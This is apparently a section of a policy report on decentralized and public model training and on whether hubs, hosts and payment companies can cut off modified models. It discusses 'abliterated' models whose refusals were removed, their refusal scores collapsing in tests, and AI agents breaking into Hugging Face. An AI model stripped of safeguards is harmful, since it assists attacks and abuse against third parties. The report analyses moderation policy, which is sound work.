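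### Machines that fail or cheat

Accelerators fail even in data centres. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B. In their own run, which trained Pluralis-8B over the internet, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days.

Agora divides the model into seven consecutive stages, and each machine holds only one, so people could take part with consumer graphics cards. The software sends each batch through whichever machines are available and compresses the data passed between stages by a factor of about 100. The run processed 63% as many tokens as a central cluster with the same total computing power would have.

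Contributors may also be dishonest. If a project pays for computing, someone might submit random numbers or copy another contributor's work. Covenant-72B used a validator, a program that measured the model's prediction error on a small batch of text before and after applying a contribution. A drop in error, for example from 2.500 to 2.498, counted in the contribution's favour, and a rise counted against it. The validator also compared the improvement on the data assigned to that contributor with the improvement on other data. A contribution that helped more with the other data got a negative score, because its sender had probably not done the assigned work.

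### The runs so far

The table gives the main runs and, for comparison, a model that Meta trained in its own data centres. Operations are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that Lidin and colleagues gave to four of the models. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Operations | Knowledge test |
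|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved sites | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved sites only | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 at a time, at least 70 in all | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 contributors' machines | 2.6 × 10²² | Not compared |
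| Llama 2 70B (Meta, 2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | One company | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computation in the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ in the American state laws. It did slightly better than Llama 2 70B on the knowledge test with just over half the computation. That is an achievement for strangers on the internet, but Llama 2 came out in July 2023. Consilience, which Nous trained on its Psyche network, did no better than chance on this test, so a large run does not guarantee a useful model.

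The chat version of Covenant-72B is also far behind current assistants. It scored 40.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test, while INTELLECT-3 scored 81.9%, although the two teams may have run the test differently. Covenant-72B's fine-tuning data left out examples with reasoning, so a community that wanted a reasoning model would have to add that training.

Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run without approval, but each contributor needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators. Renting eight costs over $31,000 a month at the November 2026 price of $5.45 an hour each. Judging by the length of the rounds and the number of contributors, the run took about 80 days and 260,000 accelerator-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at that price. Counting contributors whose work the validator did not use brings the total nearer $2 million. Ai2 spent $2.75 million on Olmo 3 and got about twice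 as much computation, so training over the internet doesn't seem to be cheaper, but it spares any single group from having to own or rent the whole cluster.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems, and the machines that do this send back text instead of a huge set of weight changes. They can also use a model that is a few steps out of date, so they don't have to wait for each update. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines this way to train QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computation as those that updated the weights.

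A church could rent a small cluster to update an existing open-weight model while its members' computers generated answers to moral questions. This may be the most practical way to use pooled computers to change a model's values. The church would still need a judge to score the answers, and each member's computer would have to be able to run the model.

### Public and donated computers

Governments and universities can also pretrain models without an AI company. The Swiss consortium that Mozilla describes published the training data of its national model, Apertus, so a Swiss school can check what the model was trained on, which it can't do with Qwen.

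Larger public projects are under way. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how engineers scaled up pretraining for a model of about one trillion parameters on shared public computers in the EU. Many had thought this unfeasible, partly because the connections between the machines were a bottleneck.

Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, relies on donated computing. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced the gift, which came from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. The model has 535 billion parameters, uses 23 billion of them for each token, and was due to finish pretraining on 1 December 2026. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports a plan for 18.75 trillion tokens and about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations,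 nearly six times as many as Covenant-72B used. The team first trained a series of smaller models, from 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, to catch faults, which took about 1% as much computation as the final run.

Marin's 11 systems contain 72 accelerators each. Renting them for three months at $5.45 per accelerator per hour would cost about $9.3 million, a large sum for a charity, though a government could easily afford it. The project publishes its code, data recipe, training curves and failed experiments during the training run, so outsiders can question a choice before the model is finished.

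Both routes depend on the continued goodwill of a parliament or a donor. They also serve a broad public. A Tibetan association might trust a European national model more than a Chinese one, but a national model could treat a small religious minority's beliefs much as the majority does.

### Whose values would the model have?

A community that pretrains its own model avoids a company's post-training, but the model's values won't necessarily be the community's own. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, and few traditions have that much text. A seminary library of 10,000 books, at about 130,000 tokens each, would supply 1.3 billion tokens, or around 0.1% of what Covenant-72B was trained on. The rest would have to come from elsewhere, usually the web.

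Lidin and colleagues took nearly all their training text from DCLM, a public collection of web pages. Pluralis-8B was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered to favour educational pages. Whoever designs such a filter decides which pages count as good, and a community such as a monastery might choose different ones.

People who contribute computing have little say in what the model learns. Covenant-72B's contributors trained on assigned data, and someone who trained on sermons instead would probably have failed the validator's check. Agora's admission service can reject a machine that runs altered software. Such rules protect a run from sabotage, but they also leave the organisers in charge of the training.

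Company models can influence these projects too. INTELLECT-2 started from an Alibaba model, so it inherited whatever values Alibaba had trained into it. In a short final phase of Covenant-72B's pretraining, about 27% of the text was instruction data and 20% was synthetic web text, which other models presumably wrote. The chat version was then trained on public collections of conversations. Such collections often contain answers from company models, as the training data for Olmo 3 and Hermes 4 does.

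A community that pretrains its own model can at least decide how the training text portrays AI assistants. But Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AI worked almost as well when added only at the end of pretraining as when included throughout. A community can do that last stage on an existing base checkpoint for far less money than pretraining from scratch.

What the organisers do with the finished weights matters as much as how they train them. Covenant AI released intermediate and final checkpoints under the Apache licence, so people who want to customize the model can start from several points in its training. By contrast, Pluralis's *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way for many people to train and run a model without anyone ever assembling the full weights. The contributors could then charge for its use and share the income.

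A community might own part of such a model and still have less freedom to change it than someone who downloads Qwen. Pluralis-8B does not seem to have reached that point. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party possesses the full weights, but Pluralis ran machines at every stage and hosted the service that saved checkpoints, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model.

### Decisions by token holders

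Covenant AI coordinated its run through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards contributors with tokens. Under Bittensor's official rules, as described in *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* (2026), three members of the Opentensor Foundation propose upgrades and the 12 validators with the largest stakes vote on them. Voting power therefore depends on wealth in the network, so a hedge fund could buy influence, while a church with a million members and no tokens would have no vote.

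Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, about a month after it published the model. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026), Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of the network. Dare said Steeves had stopped token payments to Covenant's projects, removed the team's power to moderate its own channels, and sold tokens to pressure the team. Steeves responded without addressing the accusations. The price of the network's token fell 15% within two hours, which also reduced the value of contributors' rewards on other projects.

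These are one side's allegations, but the dispute shows a risk for any community that relies on such a network. The dispute could not affect the published weights of Covenant-72B, but the next training run became less certain because Covenant AI had lost the system that recruited and paid its contributors.

A community could instead run a smaller project with an elected committee and machines its members own. The committee would have to decide which texts to include and what the assistant should say about disputed questions. Voting by token holders doesn't make those decisions easier.

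### Could this route catch up?

Epoch AI's estimates give the best case for optimism. The computation used in the largest decentralized runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or roughly 20 times a year, while leading companies' training runs grew 5 times a year. The decentralized runs were about 1,000 times smaller. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close after

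t = ln(1,000) / ln(4) ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, and the organization thinks slow connections probably won't be the main limit. In December 2025 it estimated that better compression alone could allow models eight times as large as INTELLECT-1, and three months later Covenant-72B was seven times as large. Larger models can also be easier to split into stages, because the computation grows faster than the data passing between machines.

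Finding enough machines is harder. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest of its kind so far. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly enough to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and an AI network of the same value could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times, but it doesn't expect them to catch up this decade.

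The training runs of 2026 suggest slower growth. If compute had grown 20-fold a year, a successor to Consilience would have used nearly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Covenant-72B used less than twice as many as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used far fewer.

Large companies can use these methods too. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team modified DiLoCo so that the shared weights can be updated without waiting for every site. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. Better methods for training across distant machines may therefore help Google as much as volunteers.

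Prime Intellect's history also suggests that decentralized training is a fallback. After two decentralized runs, the company trained INTELLECT-3 in a central cluster. Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) reports that it now sells computing and training tools to more than 6,000 customers and says it earns over $100 million a year. The Information's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* calls it a "neocloud", a company that rents out AI computing.

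Community pretraining also has to compete with models that people can already download. A diocese would get a far better assistant by retraining Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro than by starting from Covenant-72B. For now, community pretraining makes most sense for people who object to company models on principle, or who need to control a model's training data from the beginning.

### Harder to regulate

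Governments can monitor training that happens in large data centres, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes are easy to detect and belong to only a few organisations. If thousands of people could train a dangerous model on scattered machines, inspecting data centres would no longer be enough. Epoch AI warns that decentralised training limits which models a government can regulate this way.

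The decentralized runs so far are too small for this to be urgent, and they are less anonymous than the word "decentralized" suggests. Covenant-72B had a named company behind it, and its contributors exchanged data through Cloudflare's storage service. Pluralis controlled admission to its run and could expel a machine by refusing to renew its credentials. A government that wanted to stop either run would have known whom to contact. A future network with no organiser or central storage would be harder to stop, especially if its contributors lived in dozens of countries.

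## Can platforms and payment companies cut off modified models?

A church that has retrained a model on its own machines doesn't need anyone's permission to use it. If it wants other parishes to use the model, it will probably upload the weights to a model hub, a website where people share models. Some parishes will also need a company to run the model for them. Several businesses involved in sharing or running the model can refuse to do so.

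| Step | Who can refuse | Usual grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | Hubs such as Hugging Face and ModelScope | Content policy or the law |
| Running the model on a personal computer | Almost nobody | None, since the program works offline |
| Running it as an online service | Hosting companies and the data centres they rent from | Terms of service, reputation or lack of demand |
| Charging for it | Card networks and payment processors | Financial risk and their own content rules |

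### What the hubs allow

People openly trade models that don't refuse requests. After members of Congress watched a demonstration of such models in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said the software was available on "kind of the black market". NPR corrected him, noting that people can download the models and the tools for making them from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are ordinary websites.

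Hugging Face's rules are mostly about what a model is for. Uploaders must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk of a model producing child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to a copy of the *Hugging Face Content Policy* kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The policy also bans content designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove a model or suspend an account, and the uploader can appeal. None of these clauses prohibits removing a model's refusals.

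Hugging Face doesn't apply the rules consistently. It took down the GLM-5.3 derivative whose maker had advertised it for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without refusals. Other uploaders were still openly marketing models for hacking. The company did not answer when he asked why it had removed one model and left the rest.

This may be partly because Hugging Face relies heavily on complaints. Anyone can report a model for an ethical or legal problem, which opens a public discussion on the model's page, according to the company's *Moderation*. A model that nobody reports may stay up for a long time.

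GitHub mainly stores software, so its role is hosting the tools that remove refusals from models. These tools contain no weights and no dangerous knowledge, so they are harder to ban as malicious code than a model sold for hacking. Weidmann told NPR he was working to keep his tool available in case platforms start taking down the models people make with it.

According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, Alibaba's hub. Given Chinese regulators' priorities, a model like R1 1776 might have more trouble there than on Hugging Face. A Confucian academy's model probably wouldn't, unless its outputs included opinions about the Chinese Communist Party.

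### A few accounts supply most downloads

The 8,608 repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* came from 1,303 accounts and had about 43.1 million recorded downloads by September 2025. That is a small part of what people download from Hugging Face, where a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. The number of new uncensored models per month grew fastest in the second half of 2024. Growth had slowed by the time the study ended, apparently because developers were releasing fewer notable models to modify.

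| Accounts, ranked by downloads | Share of all recorded downloads |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 60.6% |
| Top 10 | 76.8% |
| Top 20 | 85.8% |

On these figures, Hugging Face could remove the source of most downloads by suspending twenty accounts. The largest account alone had 1,593 of the repositories. But many of these accounts seem to specialise in converting models into formats that run on ordinary computers. Another well-known one had published converted copies of both modified and unmodified models, and suspending an account like that would remove the unmodified ones too. A small religious publisher may depend on such a volunteer to convert its tutor for parishioners' laptops.

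Other people could also re-upload the same files. It is hard to tell from download counts how quickly they would, but people have done something similar with image models.

### Civitai loses its card payments

Civitai is a website where people share image models and generate pictures with them, paying in a site currency called Buzz. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had backed it. Repeated reports had linked it to sexual images of real people made without their consent, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

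Civitai (2025) wrote in October that payment processors had told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. In early May it banned some kinds of adult content and tightened its rules on depicting real people, hoping this would satisfy the processors.

Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that its card processor would stop serving the site that Friday. In an update, it said the processor had stopped a day early without warning. The company expected to accept cards again within a month. Days later, it banned all content depicting real people and called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", according to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, a repost of a 404 Media report.

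Card payments did not return that summer. Civitai tried gift cards and cryptocurrency, but the number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October it turned Civitai Green, previously a filtered view of the main site, into a separate site that takes cards and allows no sexual content. The main site kept its adult material and remained without card payments. Civitai also announced plans for software that would let any community run its own version of the site, so that no payment company or government could shut them all down. The figures and the account of the ultimatum come only from Civitai, which had a strong incentive to present itself as the victim.

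404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that by July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that one prolific uploader had ties to a project to archive Civitai's models. In response, Hugging Face said that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and encouraged people to report it. Tensor.Art, a rival of Civitai, came under the same pressure in July and "temporarily" restricted models for pornography and celebrity likenesses (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

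The payment companies changed Civitai's rules and caused it to lose half its paying customers, but they didn't get rid of the models. They may have made the models harder for casual users to find. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that a few models produce a disproportionate share of sexual AI videos and that people get variants of these models largely through a few platforms, so even an incomplete ban on one large platform could reduce abuse.

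### Would it work for language models?

Payment companies have less power over Hugging Face than they had over Civitai, because Hugging Face's public models are free to download, so there is no sale for a processor to block. The company's new owner will also be hard to intimidate by threatening to cut off card payments. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced that Nvidia had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for the hub and promised that it would keep supporting models "from every model builder", but he did not mention modified models. Nvidia also needs the US government's permission to export its best chips, so the government may find it easier to influence Hugging Face than before.

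The harm from modified language models is also harder to see. A fake nude has an identifiable victim, who can complain to a platform or a newspaper. When someone uses a language model at home to write scam messages, the victims usually don't learn which model wrote them. Hacking is the clearest exception, because researchers can test a model's ability to hack before anyone gets hurt.

Businesses that sell access to modified language models are more exposed to being cut off. *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (heise online, 2026) describes a start-up that sells such access, and notes both its value to security teams and the new risks of misuse. If payment processors dropped the company, it would presumably lose customers much as Civitai did.

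A seminary that charges for its tutor would depend on the same payment processors, but they have shown little interest in doctrine. By contrast, 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* says the processors have long discriminated against sexual content and sex work, and describes pressure on Itch.io, a shop for independent games. A publisher that retrains a model to write erotic novels, or a charity that wants frank answers about sex, has more reason to worry about losing payment services than the seminary does.

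### Laws aimed at distribution

Britain is using criminal law as well as asking platforms to act. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says it will be illegal to adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Another section of the Act covers making or supplying tools that produce fake intimate images, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*.

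The offence of possession matters because it applies to a copy on someone's own computer, which no hub or payment company can reach. The Act protects a hosting service that unknowingly stores such a generator for a user, provided the service removes it promptly on finding out. That gives a hub a strong reason to act on a credible report, and it makes removal the safer choice even when a report is doubtful, since leaving the file up could lead to prosecution and deleting it does the hub almost no harm. These offences concern image tools, so they wouldn't apply to a language model trained to reason like a Stoic.

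Elsewhere in Europe, pressure on Hugging Face grew in July 2026. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on the hub, and seven undressed the person in a photograph on request. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that only 3% of the tools in the audit had any moderation. She writes that a European ban on "nudify" apps is close but may not cover tools on a hub, because they don't have to be apps. France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal content (Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

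The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter asking Hugging Face what review a tool had to pass before the public could use it. The question carried no penalty, but it hints at what stricter liability would involve. A hub responsible for every derivative would have to check uploads in advance or accept them only from people it trusts. Alibaba could easily satisfy such a requirement, but a Tibetan cultural association uploading its first model might wait weeks for a reviewer who reads Tibetan.

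Some people are preparing for removals by copying models to peer-to-peer networks, where users download files from one another. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers copies with checksums, so users can confirm that a file matches the original on Hugging Face. For now, it accepts only models that are on Hugging Face, so it can preserve a model only if someone copies it before Hugging Face removes it. It also works best for small files. The page listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 765 gigabytes, with apparently one computer sharing it. If that computer uploads at 20 megabits per second, the download takes three and a half days.

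### Large models need a host

The most common model size in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* was 8.1 billion parameters, which a good personal computer can run, but most people need someone else's machines to run the largest models. The file sizes in the table come from Pirate Face for the first three rows and from the earlier estimate for Kimi K3. The rent is for 80-gigabyte accelerators at $2.74 an hour each, running continuously for 30 days, and doesn't account for the extra memory needed to process text.

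| Model | Size | Accelerators | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, compressed | 12 GB | None, a consumer graphics card will do | None |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56 GB | 1 | $1,970 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 765 GB | 10 | $19,700 |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits per parameter | 1.4 TB | 18 | $35,500 |

A hosting company that offers the ordinary Kimi K3 spreads the rent over all its customers, but a diocese with its own full version has to pay all of it. That comes to about $178 per user each month with 200 regular users, or $1.78 with 20,000, not counting the extra machines needed to serve them. For most communities, the bill will be a bigger obstacle than any host's content policy.

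LoRA can greatly reduce the cost of hosting the diocese's model, because a host can keep one copy of the original model in memory and apply the diocese's add-on only to the diocese's requests. Many communities could then share the same accelerators. But the host has to support add-ons for that model, and it can refuse any it dislikes. Kimi K3's licence also requires larger inference services to make their own agreement with Moonshot, which may limit the number of available hosts.

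Hosts have become more willing to run models that don't refuse requests. In October 2025 OpenRouter offered only one uncensored model. By autumn 2026, AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* was advertising modified versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from several independent providers. *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, a vendor's page, offers a modified GLM-5.3 to security testers, researchers and government contractors. These services' customers all want roughly the same thing, a model that doesn't refuse, so one modified copy can serve thousands of them. But communities with different values want different models, and a host may turn down one modified for Lutherans simply because too few people would pay for it.

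### Telling a different outlook from a missing safeguard

*Announcing our new Community Policy* explains Hugging Face's content policy largely in terms of consent, covering both what users see and how the platform's content represents people's identities. Hugging Face therefore has a reason to remove a model that generates nude images of a named actress without her consent, but no obvious reason to remove one trained to oppose divorce. The policy also lets the company moderate "other types of Content" as the technology changes (ConductAtlas), so the maker of an unpopular political model has no firm guarantee that it will stay up.

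The case for stricter moderation is mainly that platforms make modified models easy to get. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this was different from distributing the modified models on a mass scale without restriction. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, the original model scored about 90% on three tests of refusing dangerous requests. The version modified to remove refusals scored 3%, 2% and 12%, with no significant loss of ability. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but such a large difference is hard to attribute to bias.

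Some people have good reasons to want such a model. NPR mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Hugging Face itself needed a model to analyse an attack in July 2026, after AI agents broke into its systems. Boudier (2026) writes in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that the company first tried leading commercial models, without success. He advises security teams to have an open model running on their own machines before they need it.

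Labels are a poor way to decide which models to remove, because people use "uncensored" for models that help with ransomware, models that write villains and models that talk about Tiananmen. A hub could instead test behaviour by sending each derivative the same set of hazardous requests. In August 2026 AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically finds tools on Hugging Face capable of making nonconsensual nudes, and concluded that such detection is technically feasible. Something similar should be possible for language models, although running every large derivative would be expensive.

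Even a good test would wrongly flag many models. Suppose a hub checks 10,000 derivatives, of which 100 have lost their hazard safeguards. If the test catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it flags 95 models correctly and 198 incorrectly. About two thirds of the flagged models would still have their safeguards, so someone would have to look at each one before removing it.

A strict rule based on such tests would also exclude models that nobody meant to ban. Base checkpoints would probably fail, so the hub would have to exempt them or lose the models that governments and researchers most want to build on. If a Catholic school had accidentally weakened its model's safeguards, the hub could send the school the failed answers and give it a few weeks to fix the model before taking the model down.
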